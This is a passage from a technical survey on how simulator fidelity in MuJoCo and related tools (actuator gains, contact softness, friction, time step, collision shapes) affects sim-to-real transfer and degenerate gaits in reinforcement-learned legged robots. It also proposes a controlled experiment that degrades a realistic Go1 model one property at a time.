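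A high gain also makes the motor saturate sooner. At a gain of 350, the knee reaches its torque limit when the target is 6° away, compared with 58° at the file's gain. The policy is then limited to nearly all-or-nothing control, with full torque either forwards or backwards. Lower gains therefore do more to discourage trembling, high-frequency gaits than changing to position actuators does on its own.

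They don't rule such gaits out, because the policy can exaggerate its targets. A 25-cycle movement of the target over the knee's full range could still move the lower leg by several degrees. Low gains also make the robot sag. If two legs carry a Go1 and each knee is 10 centimetres horizontally from its foot, each knee has to hold about 6 N·m and settles about 10° from its target. A policy learns to compensate by aiming past the pose it needs, but the offset it learns is correct only if the gain is right.

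According to MuJoCo Menagerie, policies trained on the MJX version in MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training environments by Zakka and colleagues, worked on a real G1. This is good evidence for the revised model as a whole, at least for the motions those policies used. It doesn't show how much the gains contributed, because the collision shapes and solver settings changed in the same revision and the README describes no comparison with the old gains. Google DeepMind gave the G1 model its B grade in 2024, before the revision.

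### Experiments with better motor models

The clearest test of motor realism used the Bullet engine rather than MuJoCo. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They first took a robot apart and weighed and measured every link, so the simulated body was already accurate when they turned to the motors.

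With Bullet's standard position controller, training produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell over immediately. This controller adjusts each motor so that the joint satisfies the control equation at the end of every time step, which no physical controller can do. Tan and colleagues point out that this keeps a simulated joint stable at gains that would make a real one oscillate.

The team replaced the actuator model with a PD controller that sets a voltage and a DC motor that turns the voltage into torque, so the policies trained with torque that falls as speed rises. The real robot still sank onto its legs or failed to lift its feet. At high current, its motors produced less torque than the simple equation predicted, so the team added a curve for this loss. MuJoCo's new actuator would have had the same problem, because it also assumes a constant ratio of torque to current. The team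 then added the measured delays, which were 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

With these changes, the simulated robot learned to gallop at 1.34 metres per second, and the real one galloped at 1.18 without further training. The more accurate motor model made the simulated robot faster because the original error had kept the policy from learning a good gait.

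Tan and colleagues also measured how much performance dropped from simulation to the real robot on a second task, trotting. For each of three training methods, they trained 100 policies, selected the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each one three times on the robot. This is a demanding test because selecting the best of 100 policies in simulation favours those that benefit from the simulator's errors.

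| Simulation used for training | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard motors, no delay | Good | Poor |
| Standard motors, no delay, random pushes | Good | Poor |
| Improved motors, measured delay, random pushes | Good | Similar to simulation |

Random pushes during training, a common way to make policies robust, couldn't compensate for inaccurately simulated motors. The table combines the motor and delay improvements, but the team reports that policies failed on the robot if either was missing. This is strong evidence that motor errors can make a policy fail even when the body's shape and mass are right. It is weaker evidence about degenerate behaviour, since a trot that fails on hardware is still an attempt at what the designers wanted.

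The policy's inputs also affected how well it transferred to the robot. Policies that received the motor angles as well as the body's tilt scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs let a policy fit details of the simulation that the real robot doesn't share. The improved motor model evidently hadn't removed those details.

The next step was to learn the motor's behaviour from data. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo and colleagues used recordings from ANYmal, a robot whose motors drive its joints through springs and are hard to describe with a simple equation. They trained a neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and velocities, then added the network to the simulator. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real ANYmal without further training,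 and the robot ran faster than it had with earlier controllers.

Cha and colleagues note that learned models can require measurements of joint torque, which many robots can't make. They also argue that domain randomisation is limited. Randomising a simulator's masses, friction and gains has the same effect on the motion as adding a torque at each joint, but it can only produce torques that the simulator's equations can generate. For example, it can't produce cogging if the equations don't include it.

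Cha and colleagues instead add a torque computed by a small neural network with random weights, which they redraw at the start of every episode. This exposes the policy to many kinds of torque error that vary with the robot's state, in the hope that the real error resembles one of them. They report better robustness than with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and on the real TOCABI robot. The method doesn't make the motor model more accurate, but it discourages the policy from relying on any one motor error.

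Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026), in *TAM*, correct the real robot's torques so that it moves like the simulated one, which reverses the usual approach. They trained policies on an ideal model of the Franka Panda arm, with no joint friction and the manufacturer's masses. On the real arm, a neural network uses up to 12 seconds of recent motion to estimate how the arm differs from the ideal model, then adjusts the torque command 1,000 times a second without changing the policy.

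| Task | Ideal simulation | Real arm, uncorrected | Real arm, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box (21 real trials) | 84.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Flipping a cube (50 real trials) | 73.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% |

The correction recovered about four-fifths of the lost success in pushing and nearly all of it in flipping. In pushing, successes rose from 10 to 16 with 21 trials, so the exact fraction is uncertain. The network also compensates for differences outside the motors, including wrong masses and unknown loads, when torque can offset them. Still, the recovery suggests that most of the success these policies lost on the real arm was due to how the arm responded to torque, and much less to errors in vision or contact.

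The method works only within the motors' torque limits. If matching the ideal model requires more torque than the real motor can produce, the command saturates and the real robot still doesn't match the model. A policy that had learned to depend on an overpowered simulated motor would still fail, even if the network estimated the error accurately.

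## Collision shapes, contact and time step

A robot's motors make it walk by pushing its feet against the floor, so its gait also depends on how the simulator handles contact. The model file lists the shapes that can touch and how soft they are, and the engine approximates the contact forces at fixed time steps. A better model file can correct the shapes but can't remove the engine's approximations.

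### Shapes for drawing and shapes for contact

A manufacturer's design files describe a robot's shell with detailed meshes of small triangles. These meshes look good on screen but make contact slow to compute. Also, with few exceptions, MuJoCo can only compute contact between convex shapes. A shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex but a cup isn't.

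Each Menagerie model therefore has two sets of shapes. In the convention Zakka describes, the visual shapes carry the manufacturer's meshes and have two settings, contype and conaffinity, equal to zero. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, two shapes can normally collide only if the contype of one shares a bit with the conaffinity of the other. Zero has no bits set, so the visual meshes pass through everything. The collision shapes are boxes, spheres and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) wherever these fit the part well enough. For example, one region of the Panda's fingertip is a box measuring 17 by 8 by 17 millimetres.

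Simple shapes also make contact more predictable. On a flat floor, a sphere touches at one point, a capsule at up to two and a box at up to four. Standard algorithms for convex meshes find only one contact point even when two flat surfaces meet, so a mesh foot could rock on a box-shaped step. Since version 3.8.0 (April 2026), MuJoCo has looked for several points in such cases by default, so the same robot model can stand differently in versions before and after the change.

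The Gym bodies use the same capsules and spheres for display and collision. The shapes may be crude, but a user can see what will touch.

MuJoCo ignores contact between a body and its parent, whatever their shapes, because neighbouring parts overlap at the joint and would otherwise always be in contact. A Go1's lower leg therefore can't collide with the thigh, and only the knee's joint limit stops the leg from folding through itself.

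### Convex hulls

MuJoCo accepts a non-convex mesh as a collision shape and draws it correctly, but for contact it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched rubber sheet would form around it. Zakka describes this replacement as silent, though users who know to look can display the hulls in MuJoCo's viewer.

A flat L-shaped bracket shows how large the error can be. If both arms are 20 centimetres long on the outside and 5 centimetres wide, the bracket covers 175 square centimetres. Its hull also fills half of the open square between the arms, so it covers 287.5 square centimetres, which is 64% more. Two rectangles would reproduce the bracket exactly.

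The fifth link of Menagerie's Panda is too complex in shape for one hull, so the file uses the same solution and divides the link into three convex pieces. The programs V-HACD and CoACD can automatically cut a mesh into nearly convex parts.

An unwanted hull adds invisible solid material to the robot. This can prevent useful behaviour, such as when it fills in a hook so that the hook can't hold anything. It could also permit an exploit if an arm learned to push a box with a surface that the real arm doesn't have. This possible exploit is an inference from the geometry, not a documented case. A careful robot file would prevent it by using a correct set of convex pieces.

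### How far a resting object sinks

MuJoCo's soft contacts let two solid shapes overlap slightly while the engine pushes them apart. For each contact, it combines two accelerations:

a = d × a_ref + (1 − d) × a_free

Here a_free is the acceleration the shapes would have if the contact exerted no force, and a_ref is the reference acceleration that a spring and damper would produce. The impedance d, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two accelerations. When d is close to 1 the contact is almost rigid, and when d is close to 0 it exerts almost no force.

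If p is the depth of the overlap and v is the speed at which it deepens, the reference acceleration is:

a_ref = −b × v − k × p

The model file sets d, b and k through two groups of numbers. The first, solimp, determines d. The second, solref, contains a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ. From these, the engine computes the damping b and the stiffness k so that the contact behaves approximately like a spring and damper with those properties, which requires d × k to be about 1/(Tζ)².

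Now suppose a block rests on the floor. It isn't moving, so a and v are both zero, and without the floor it would fall at the acceleration of gravity, g. The first equation becomes:

0 = −d × k × p + (1 − d) × g

Solving for the depth and substituting for d × k gives:

p = (1 − d) × g × T² × ζ²

Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page gives MuJoCo's default time constant as 0.02 seconds and its default damping ratio as 1. With these values, p is (1 − d) × 3.9 millimetres. By default, d rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at an overlap of 1 millimetre, so the block sinks between 0.2 and 0.4 millimetres. Using the value of d at the depth where the block rests gives about 0.35 millimetres.

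The block's mass does not appear in the formula, so a heavy block sinks as far as a light one. On a real rubber mat, the heavy block would sink further. The default floor doesn't behave like a material with a fixed stiffness because the engine scales the contact force to the mass.

A robot's foot can sink much further than a block because a strong motor can push a light foot down far harder than gravity does. If the leg would accelerate the unsupported foot at 20 times g, the formula gives a depth of about 4 millimetres. Model authors can change solref and solimp for any shape, so a particular model's feet may be softer or harder than this.

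According to MuJoCo, soft contact is not necessarily a flaw, because all real materials deform, designers often make the parts of a robot that touch things soft, and perfectly rigid contact is also an approximation. This is a fair defence of soft contact in general, but it doesn't show that the default contact parameters match a particular foot on a particular floor. The engine also assumes that surfaces recover their shape completely before the next contact. If a policy taps the robot's feet very quickly, they would land on an undeformed surface each time in simulation, while real rubber might still be compressed.

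### Friction and slipping

Friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the sideways force can reach at most 0.8 times the force pressing the surfaces together. A block should therefore not slide on any slope with a gradient below 0.8, but in MuJoCo it creeps downhill.

The creep occurs because the spring in the contact acts only perpendicular to the surface. Along the surface there is only damping, which resists motion but never pulls the block back. If a steady push would accelerate the block at a rate a without friction, the block settles at a speed of:

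v = (1 − d) × a × T / 2

A block on a 10° slope would accelerate at 1.7 metres per second squared without friction. With friction, a block modelled as a single contact with default settings slips at about 1.5 millimetres per second, or 9 centimetres a minute. If a leg pushes a light foot sideways with a force that would accelerate it at 20 times g without friction, the foot slips at about 10 centimetres per second, provided that the force stays within the friction limit.

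This slip is unlikely to explain fast gaits, because a foot that pushes backwards also slips backwards, which slows the robot. The slip matters more for behaviour that relies on a foot staying still or sliding slowly under load. MuJoCo offers an extra calculation, NoSlip, that suppresses the slip but can occasionally make complex contacts unstable.

Two other choices affect friction:

- **The shape of the friction limit.** The same maximum force in every direction gives a circular limit. MuJoCo can replace the circle with a diamond, which is sometimes faster to compute. The diamond allows full friction along two axes but only 71% of it diagonally between them, so a foot's grip can depend on the direction in which it pushes.
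- **Resistance to twisting.** The ordinary type of frictional contact resists sliding but not spinning on the spot. A body balanced on one ball-shaped foot, like the Gym Humanoid's, could therefore swivel freely. A real foot touches the ground over a small area and resists. MuJoCo can add this resistance, but the model's author has to request it.

Free swivelling might make it easier to learn the swirling gaits that Mania and colleagues found on the Humanoid, but nobody appears to have tested this.

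### The time step

MuJoCo checks for contact once per time step, so a fast foot can be well inside the floor before the engine applies any force to it. The contact spring then starts compressed, even though no work went into compressing it.

We can estimate how much energy this adds. A foot that arrives at speed v can travel up to v × h into the floor during a time step of length h. With the default damping ratio, the energy stored in the spring at that depth, divided by the foot's kinetic energy, is:

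(h / T)²

The table uses the default T of 0.02 seconds and a foot that lands at 3 metres per second.

| Time step | Greatest depth before any force acts | Unearned energy, as a share of kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 6 mm | 1% |
| 4 ms | 12 mm | 4% |
| 10 ms | 30 mm | 25% |

The Go1's MJX file uses a step of 4 milliseconds and the HalfCheetah uses 10. The last column is an upper limit, and the default damping absorbs this energy when a passive object, such as a falling block, lands. But a policy can time its motor commands to the landing, so it might recover some of the energy.

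Stiffening the contact by halving T makes a resting block sink only a quarter as far, but it quadruples the unearned energy. Reducing both errors also requires a shorter time step, which slows the simulation. MuJoCo's documentation describes the time step as "perhaps the single most important parameter" that a user can adjust.

In September 2026 MuJoCo added the discrete integrator, which keeps stiff contacts stable at any time step. It normally replaces a contact that is too stiff for the step with the stiffest one that doesn't rebound, and it adds damping that grows with the step. A long step would then tend to remove energy instead of adding it. That error is probably less useful to a policy seeking speed, but the simulated landing is still wrong. The method is under development, and users have to select it.

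### Unfinished solutions

Contact forces depend on one another, since pressing harder with one foot takes weight off the others. MuJoCo's solver finds them all together by repeatedly improving an initial guess. If it stops too early, some forces are too large and others too small, so feet may sink or slip more than the settings imply.

MuJoCo reports that, on typical robots, ten solver iterations with an older algorithm gave forces practically indistinguishable from the exact solution. Its current default, Newton's method, converges faster. Users can also turn on a check that recomputes the forces from the resulting motion and reports any discrepancy with the solver's forces.

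Contacts can have the wrong softness even when the solver fully converges. To save time, the engine scales each contact using the robot's inertia in its starting pose. The errors are usually modest, but they can be significant for long chains of joints that move far from that pose. In severe cases, the contact becomes almost infinitely hard and the simulation fails. Version 3.9.0, from May 2026, added an option to use the exact inertia in the current pose. Without this option, the error can be largest in the contorted poses that an unusual gait might use.

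These errors would occur even with a perfect robot file. Correct masses don't change how far a foot moves between contact checks, and measured motor parameters don't make the solver converge. A rerun meant to expose these errors should use more solver iterations as well as a shorter time step.

### Fewer shapes for faster training

Training can take hundreds of millions of steps, so researchers often accept a cruder contact model to save time. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) explains why this saves time in MJX. The program reserves space in advance for every contact that could occur, so its computing time depends on the number of possible contacts, even if few of them happen. A robot and floor with 30 shapes in total have 435 possible pairs, but only four if collisions are limited to the floor and the robot's four feet.

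In tasks where a robot follows a joystick's speed commands, Playground lets only the feet collide. Other tasks, such as getting up after a fall, use a full set of simple collision shapes. The table compares training speeds on the same type of GPU.

| Robot and task | Parts that can collide | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Go1, walking on flat ground | Feet only | 417,000 |
| Go1, getting up | Whole body | 96,000 |
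| Spot, walking on flat ground | Feet only | 405,000 |
| Spot, getting up | Whole body | 267,000 |

The tasks differ in other ways, so the extra shapes may not account for the whole difference in speed.

Menagerie's MJX version of the G1 is a compromise between the two. It uses hand-designed collision shapes with a chosen set of contact pairs. Two parts pass through each other if they are not a chosen pair and their ordinary collisions are off.

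Playground makes similar simplifications for simple bodies. Its version of the control suite's HalfCheetah allows at most four solver iterations and six contact points, and its swimming tasks turn contact off.

These shortcuts could permit several exploits:

- A quadruped with feet-only collision could swing one leg through another to take a shorter path.
- It could let its trunk sink through the floor while its feet stayed on top. Playground ends a walking episode if the robot turns upside down, but a sunken trunk can still be upright.
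- A humanoid could swing an arm through its thigh if its file left out that pair.

A real robot could not do any of these things. In this respect, a Go1 model with collision shapes only on its feet is less realistic than the Gym Ant, whose torso collides with the floor.

All three are inferences from what the files leave out, not documented cases. Hardware evidence suggests they are avoidable. Zakka and colleagues ran their Go1 walking policy on grass, concrete and indoor floors without further training, so it can't have depended heavily on passing through things. The reward probably helped, because it includes terms for keeping the joints near a standard pose, limiting vertical motion and reducing foot sliding during ground contact. Someone who used the same robot file with a reward for speed alone would lose that protection.

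Removing collision shapes also removes a way to detect falls. Cha and colleagues ended a training episode whenever any part of TOCABI other than its feet made an undesired contact. These contacts can't occur in a model with collision shapes only on the feet, so the designer has to detect a fall from the robot's height or tilt.

These shortcuts may be becoming less necessary. Zakka and colleagues named more flexible GPU software, including NVIDIA's Warp, as a way around the computational burden of contacts in MJX, and MuJoCo's own Warp version was officially released in February 2026. Existing feet-only files will still lack the other collision shapes until somebody adds them.

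### A cube stuck in a robot hand

Contact errors matter even more for hands, which touch objects in several places at once. Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, to turn a 7-centimetre cube to a series of target orientations, each at least 90° from the last. During training they varied the friction, the cube's mass, the motor settings and the sensor noise.

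They then ran the policy ten times on a real hand and counted successful rotations before it dropped the cube or got stuck. The counts were 3, 27, 8, 2, 15, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 5. The median was 3.5, but two good runs raised the mean to 7.1.

The most common failure was the cube getting stuck between the fingers and palm. Less often, the index finger and thumb locked together, which the researchers attribute to flexing in the cheap hardware. They suggest that more accurate collision shapes and better camera coverage could reduce these failures.

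The simplified shapes may have contributed to the wedging by filling part of the gap where the real cube got stuck, so that the policy would have had little chance to learn to avoid it. But the team did not repeat the trials with better shapes, and there are other possible causes. The fingers sometimes hid the cube from the single camera that tracked it. The motor friction was also an estimate, set at 10% of the maximum torque and then varied during training.

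This was a failure to transfer, not an exploit. The policy turned the cube as intended in simulation, and nothing in the results suggests that it used an impossible movement to do so.

### TOCABI on softer ground

To test how much walking policies depend on the ground they trained on, Cha and colleagues trained policies for TOCABI in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator and tested them in MuJoCo with three changes absent from training. They raised the contact time constant to 0.1 seconds, made the ground uneven, and altered the shape and mass of the feet. By the earlier formula, a block would sink about 5 millimetres into the ground at that time constant, compared with 0.35 millimetres at the default setting.

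The team compared three ways of making policies robust. Ordinary domain randomisation varied friction and masses, among other things, but not the softness of the ground. The second method applied random forces, and the third, the team's own, added torques from randomly generated neural networks. They tested three policies per method for 60 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. They also ran policies on the real robot at 0.4 metres per second over a gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

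| Training method | Altered ground in MuJoCo | Gym mat, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | All fell within 6 seconds | All fell |
| Random forces | Two fell, after 12 and 52 seconds | Some succeeded; others fell or veered badly |
| Neural-network torques | None fell | All succeeded |

The simulated test combined all three changes, so it can't show how much the softness mattered. The policies trained with ordinary randomisation also performed poorly even without the changed ground. In another MuJoCo test, with the robot's normal motor settings, they averaged only 0.42 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8.

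The falls don't show that these policies had exploited the contact model either. Policies from all three methods walked successfully on the real robot across the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor. They had learned a gait that worked on hardware, but some could use it only on ground fairly similar to their training terrain.

The three methods ranked in the same order in simulation and on the mat. With so few policies, this is limited evidence, but it suggests that changing a simulator's contact settings can reveal a fragile gait before anyone risks a 100-kilogram robot.

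## Putting a realistic body under a Gym reward

Gym and Menagerie bodies differ in shape, mass, motors and contact. The most direct way to test the combined effect of these differences is to keep a Gym reward, replace the body, and see whether degenerate behaviour becomes rarer. Gymnasium has supported this swap since version 5 of its MuJoCo environments, but no published study appears to have made the comparison. The closest studies either lack a simple body for comparison or change other things along with the body.

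### Loading a Menagerie robot

In version 5, a user can give an environment a different MuJoCo model file, and the environment applies its usual reward to the new body. The Farama Foundation recommends Ant-v5 for quadrupeds and Humanoid-v5 for two-legged robots, and its announcement includes examples with three Menagerie models. The Foundation said it added them because current algorithms could already solve even the hardest of the old tasks, so researchers needed more complex robots for testing.

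Each example changes some of the environment's settings. The rows for the Ant and Humanoid show the defaults.

| Body | Environment | Allowed torso height | Control-cost weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ant-v5 | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.5 |
| Go1 | Ant-v5 | 0.195 to 0.75 m | 0.05 |
| ANYmal B | Ant-v5 | 0.48 to 0.68 m | 0.001 |
| Humanoid | Humanoid-v5 | 1.0 to 2.0 m | 0.1 |
| OP3 | Humanoid-v5 | 0.275 to 0.5 m | 0 |

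### What changes along with the body

The height range ends the episode when a Go1 drops onto its belly, but not when an Ant does. If Go1 policies crawled less than Ant policies, this difference alone could explain it. The ANYmal B's range spans just 20 centimetres, which also rules out high jumps, so the two realistic quadrupeds have different termination rules.

The control cost is a bigger problem because it stops measuring effort. An Ant's command is a share of its maximum torque, so standing with the motors off costs nothing. A Go1's command is a set of target angles in radians, and in MotrixSim's copy of the robot the knees can't straighten beyond −0.888. Even with every other target at zero, the four knees give:

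cost per action = weight × 4 × 0.888² = weight × 3.15

At the Ant's weight of 0.5, this comes to 1.58 points, more than the healthy bonus of 1. A Go1 that stood still would lose points with every action and score higher by falling over immediately. The new weight of 0.05 avoids this but leaves a smaller distortion. A crouch with the thighs at 0.9 radians and the knees at −1.8 incurs a penalty of 0.81 points per action. Straightening the legs as far as the knees allow reduces the penalty to 0.20, which raises the reward as much as moving 0.6 metres per second faster. A policy might therefore learn a stiff-legged gait because of the control signal's units, no matter how accurate the robot model is.

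Reda and colleagues also found that policies that output target angles were more likely to get stuck standing still, because holding a pose with constant targets earns the survival bonus. The problem was worst on the two-legged Walker2D, and they avoided it by first training from a wide range of starting poses. A Go1 policy might stand still more often than an Ant policy for the same reason.

The Go1's file also uses shorter physics steps than the Ant's, 2 milliseconds instead of 10, so the engine computes contact more accurately regardless of the body. The Farama Foundation's *Load custom quadruped robot environments*, a tutorial on the Go1, runs 25 physics steps per action so that each action lasts 0.05 seconds, as it does for the Ant. The shorter example in the foundation's announcement omits that setting and so uses the default of five physics steps. Its Go1 therefore acts every 0.01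 seconds, and an episode of 1,000 actions lasts 10 seconds instead of 50, which makes it a different training task from the tutorial's. The interval between actions also affects learning. In Reda and colleagues' tests, the Hopper learned best with a new action at every step, while the Humanoid learned best with one every three or four.

The announcement's OP3 example sets the control and contact penalties to zero for prototyping and removes four groups of inputs designed around the Gym Humanoid. With no penalties, the reward is only the healthy bonus plus a term for forward speed, so an OP3 that stands still earns 89% as much as one that walks at half a metre per second.

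Old scores on the Gym bodies are a poor baseline for realistic bodies. Version 5 corrected the reward in some environments, where earlier versions had given the healthy bonus to fallen bodies or left out the contact penalty. A fair comparison would need new runs on the original bodies.

The tutorial calls the Go1 "much harder" to control than the Ant, but reports no returns and no measure of how the trained robot moves. A request for further Gymnasium tutorials, copied on the volunteer site Good First Issue, includes one on custom simulation options with "an analysis of the changed behaviour".

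### Studies that looked at the movement

*MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) measured bad behaviour on a realistic body, a simulated Unitree H1. The controller planned each movement 0.35 seconds ahead, using the plain rewards of a benchmark called HumanoidBench. On the walking task, the robot scored well for the 2 seconds that an episode normally lasts, but its median reward fell almost to zero when the episode ran longer. Extra reward terms for posture, balance and gentle commands kept the reward at its maximum. The realistic body alone was not enough to produce a stable walk. But the study had no simple body for comparison, and 0.35 seconds may have been too short a planning horizon to predict the falls.

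*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) is closer to a controlled test. It compares two versions of one simulated biped under the same reward, a passive model whose joints give way when pushed and a torque model. Over ten trials, both reached similar final rewards, but the torque model took longer steps. Early in training, it also sometimes moved backwards, which the passive model never did.

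In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a real robot to resemble the Gym Ant. It is about a third of the size but heavier, at 1.2 kilograms. The team made a MuJoCo model of the robot and rewarded policies only for progress in the desired direction. In early experiments, simulated policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the feet. The real robot couldn't move this way, so this is a simulator exploit on a model of a real machine.

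The supplement to *The Open Ant* describes how the team stopped the simulated body from sliding along the floor when its legs shook at high frequency. They estimated the motors' damping from data sheets, measured joint stiffness by pressing a leg against a kitchen scale, and measured floor friction by tilting a plate. They then shook the simulated legs to check for sliding, and changed the contact settings `solref` and `solimp` to prevent it.

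This is good evidence that changing the model can prevent a particular exploit. It's weaker evidence that greater fidelity prevented this one, because the team chose the contact values to stop the sliding instead of measuring them on the robot's feet. They also added a lag of 0.12 seconds to the simulated motors. In their later experiments the policy sent a command every 0.12 seconds, and at that rate the lag alone would shrink a back-and-forth command to less than half its size.

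With the corrected model, Lupu and colleagues trained thousands of policies and tried about ten on the robot, chosen to span simulated speeds of 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All walked in the right direction, even though training used no domain randomisation. But the policy that was fastest in simulation ranked only sixth on the robot. Some of the difference may be due to the robot's cable, which tangled more often with the weaker policies. Even so, the ranking shows that removing a conspicuous exploit doesn't make simulated returns a reliable guide to which policy is best.

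### PhySA

A single number can also make a Gym reward fail on a realistic robot. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found this in *PhySA* when they tried to move a method for smoother walking from the Gym Humanoid to the Unitree G1.

PhySA adds two signals to a reward for walking at 0.5 metres per second. The first is from a vision-language model, an AI that can interpret images, which scores the gait's appearance from a short clip every 200,000 training steps. The second is from a correction module that checks the training records every 2.5 million steps and adjusts the physical penalties if progress has stalled. For example, it can increase the penalty for driving the knees. Fu and colleagues measured smoothness by the average acceleration of the joints, where lower is smoother.

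The two signals had opposite effects on joint acceleration. Used alone, the appearance score raised it by 136%, and the correction module lowered it by 29.8%. All four vision-language models the team tested gave higher scores to jerkier motion. The table compares the full method with Prompt2Policy, an earlier method with the same basic reward.

| Test | Runs per condition | Change in joint acceleration |
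|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-v5, main result | 1 | −59.5% |
| Humanoid-v5, repeated from scratch | 3 | −7.2%, not significant |
| Similar humanoid in Isaac Lab | 3 | −2.2%, not significant |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term 50 to 60 times larger | 5 | about −1%, not significant |
| Unitree G1, original bonus threshold | 3 | +3.4%, not significant |
| Unitree G1, corrected threshold, 38 settings | 3 | −1.7% on average, not significant |

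The 59.5% reduction therefore comes from one run, and the three-run repeat is a better guide to what another laboratory should expect. PhySA did better against three other baselines, with joint acceleration 26% to 32% lower over three seeds. But its Humanoid fell sooner, after an average of 74 steps (little more than a second of walking at 0.015 seconds per step), compared with 127 for ordinary training.

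One of those baselines learned a reward exploit. Its reward came from Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward code, and that code didn't penalise staying in place. The trained Humanoid moved its legs continuously but finished within 3 millimetres of where it started, collecting nearly the full bonus of 5 points per step. The team did not run the same reward on a G1 in MuJoCo, which would have shown whether a realistic body prevents this.

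### The time-step experiment

Fu and colleagues suspected that the smoothness gain disappeared in Isaac Lab because of how the two engines advance time. They retrained in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1/60 of a second, over five times as long as the usual 0.003 seconds, and kept the command rate the same. Joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold across three seeds. They attribute this to brief spikes in the contact forces, which the shorter steps had averaged out.

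A single engine setting can therefore change the smoothness measure far more than PhySA did, so smoothness figures from different simulators are hard to compare. The finding only partly supports the proposed explanation of the Isaac Lab result. PhySA's advantage is a difference between two methods, and a longer step could make both rougher by the same amount, leaving that difference unchanged. A full test of the explanation requires training the baseline at the longer step too.

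### A threshold set for the wrong robot

PhySA's reward for the Humanoid included a bonus for keeping the torso at least 1.1 metres above the ground. The G1's standing height is 0.793 metres, so it could never earn the bonus. Instead, it received a penalty of 10 points at every step, so staying on its feet longer lowered its return.

Fu and colleagues fixed this by scaling the threshold to the robot's standing height:

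0.793 × (1.1 / 1.43) = 0.61 m

After the fix, the bonus was active 94.1% of the time, but the smoothness gain still didn't appear. The best of the 38 settings reduced joint acceleration by 4.8%. The paper lists a p-value of 0.04 for that setting, but with 38 settings tested, about two would reach that level by chance.

Some threshold errors are easy to notice. If a user loaded the OP3 into Humanoid-v5 with the default height range, every episode would end after one action because the robot is far below the 1-metre minimum. The G1 error was less obvious because training continued and produced plausible figures. A minimum that is too low could be harder to spot. With a minimum of 5 centimetres, a Go1 lying on its belly would collect the healthy bonus for the whole episode, and an observer might mistake this for an exploit made possible by the new body.

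Scaling the threshold by standing height works for robots of similar shape, such as two humanoids, but not for replacing an Ant with a Go1, because the right threshold also depends on torso thickness.

The G1 result can't show whether fidelity matters, because the team changed the simulator and the body together. It also doesn't test the claim that a realistic robot model itself reduces degenerate behaviour, since PhySA tests whether a correction to the reward still helps on another robot.

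### The missing experiment

Fu and colleagues describe running the G1 in MuJoCo as the natural next step. That would keep the engine fixed, but the G1 and the Gym Humanoid differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. A better test would start with one realistic body, such as Menagerie's Go1, and gradually make it less accurate. Every version would have the same height range, control units and inputs, so the reward could stay the same.

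Each series of versions would change one property. One series might double the motors' torque limit several times, and others might reduce the armature or lengthen the physics step. The torque series would also need higher gains, because otherwise the Go1's knee could seldom use the extra torque.

Reda and colleagues describe a similar 2019 experiment by Farzad Abdolhosseini, which multiplied a body's torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits produced higher returns. With lower limits, training was more likely to get stuck, and below a certain level the body never learned to walk. The reported results are returns, so they don't show how often the gaits were degenerate. A body too weak to move would show no strange gaits, so an experiment on exploitation would have to count useful gaits as well as exploits.

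Search effort also has to be equal, so every version should get the same number of training runs and steps. Each should also get its own hyperparameter search, with the same budget, because settings that suit one version may fail on another.

The researchers would need to settle on a rule for counting exploits before training starts. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) uses a modified Ant task that counts the body as upside down when the torso tilts by more than 2.7 radians (155°), and ends the episode after one second in that position. This rule would transfer easily to a Go1 because an angle needs no rescaling. It would miss a cartwheel, which never stays inverted for a full second, so a second rule could count complete rotations. Other rules could record how often the joints reverse direction and how long parts other than the feet touch the floor.

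The researchers could tell simulator exploits from reward exploits by rerunning each flagged policy, without further training, on the most accurate version of the body with a shorter physics step. If a policy's return drops sharply, it depended on an error they had introduced. They would also have to run some of the remaining policies on hardware, because those returns could still depend on an error common to all the versions. The Open Ant would suit these hardware tests better than most robots because its motors are large for its size, its legs can't hit one another, and it can keep walking on its back if its knees have their full range. The parts cost about $2,200, or $500 with cheaper motors that overheat more easily.

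The experiment would need many more runs than usual. If a fifth of training runs produce an exploit, an experiment with three seeds will miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Reliably detecting a drop from 40% of runs to 20% takes about 80 runs for each version, or 320 for a series of four. The series would take about eight days on one GPU, assuming 200 million steps per run and the speed Zakka and colleagues reached in MuJoCo Playground for a Go1 with full-body collisions. Twenty tuning runs for each version would add another two days.

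## Unwanted high-reward behaviour that realistic bodies still allow

Reward exploits can occur even when the simulated body is realistic. Researchers have recorded them on detailed models of humanoids and arms, along with other behaviour that scored well only in simulation.

The mobile-robot case study *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguish faults in the simulator from faults in the reward. The table applies the earlier test to eight cases, sorting them by whether the behaviour would earn about the same return on the real robot.

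| Robot | Behaviour | Would it also pay on hardware? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid built from design files | Holds its waist at the 45° limit | Probably | Inference |
| Same humanoid | Creeps forward when told to stand | Probably | Inference |
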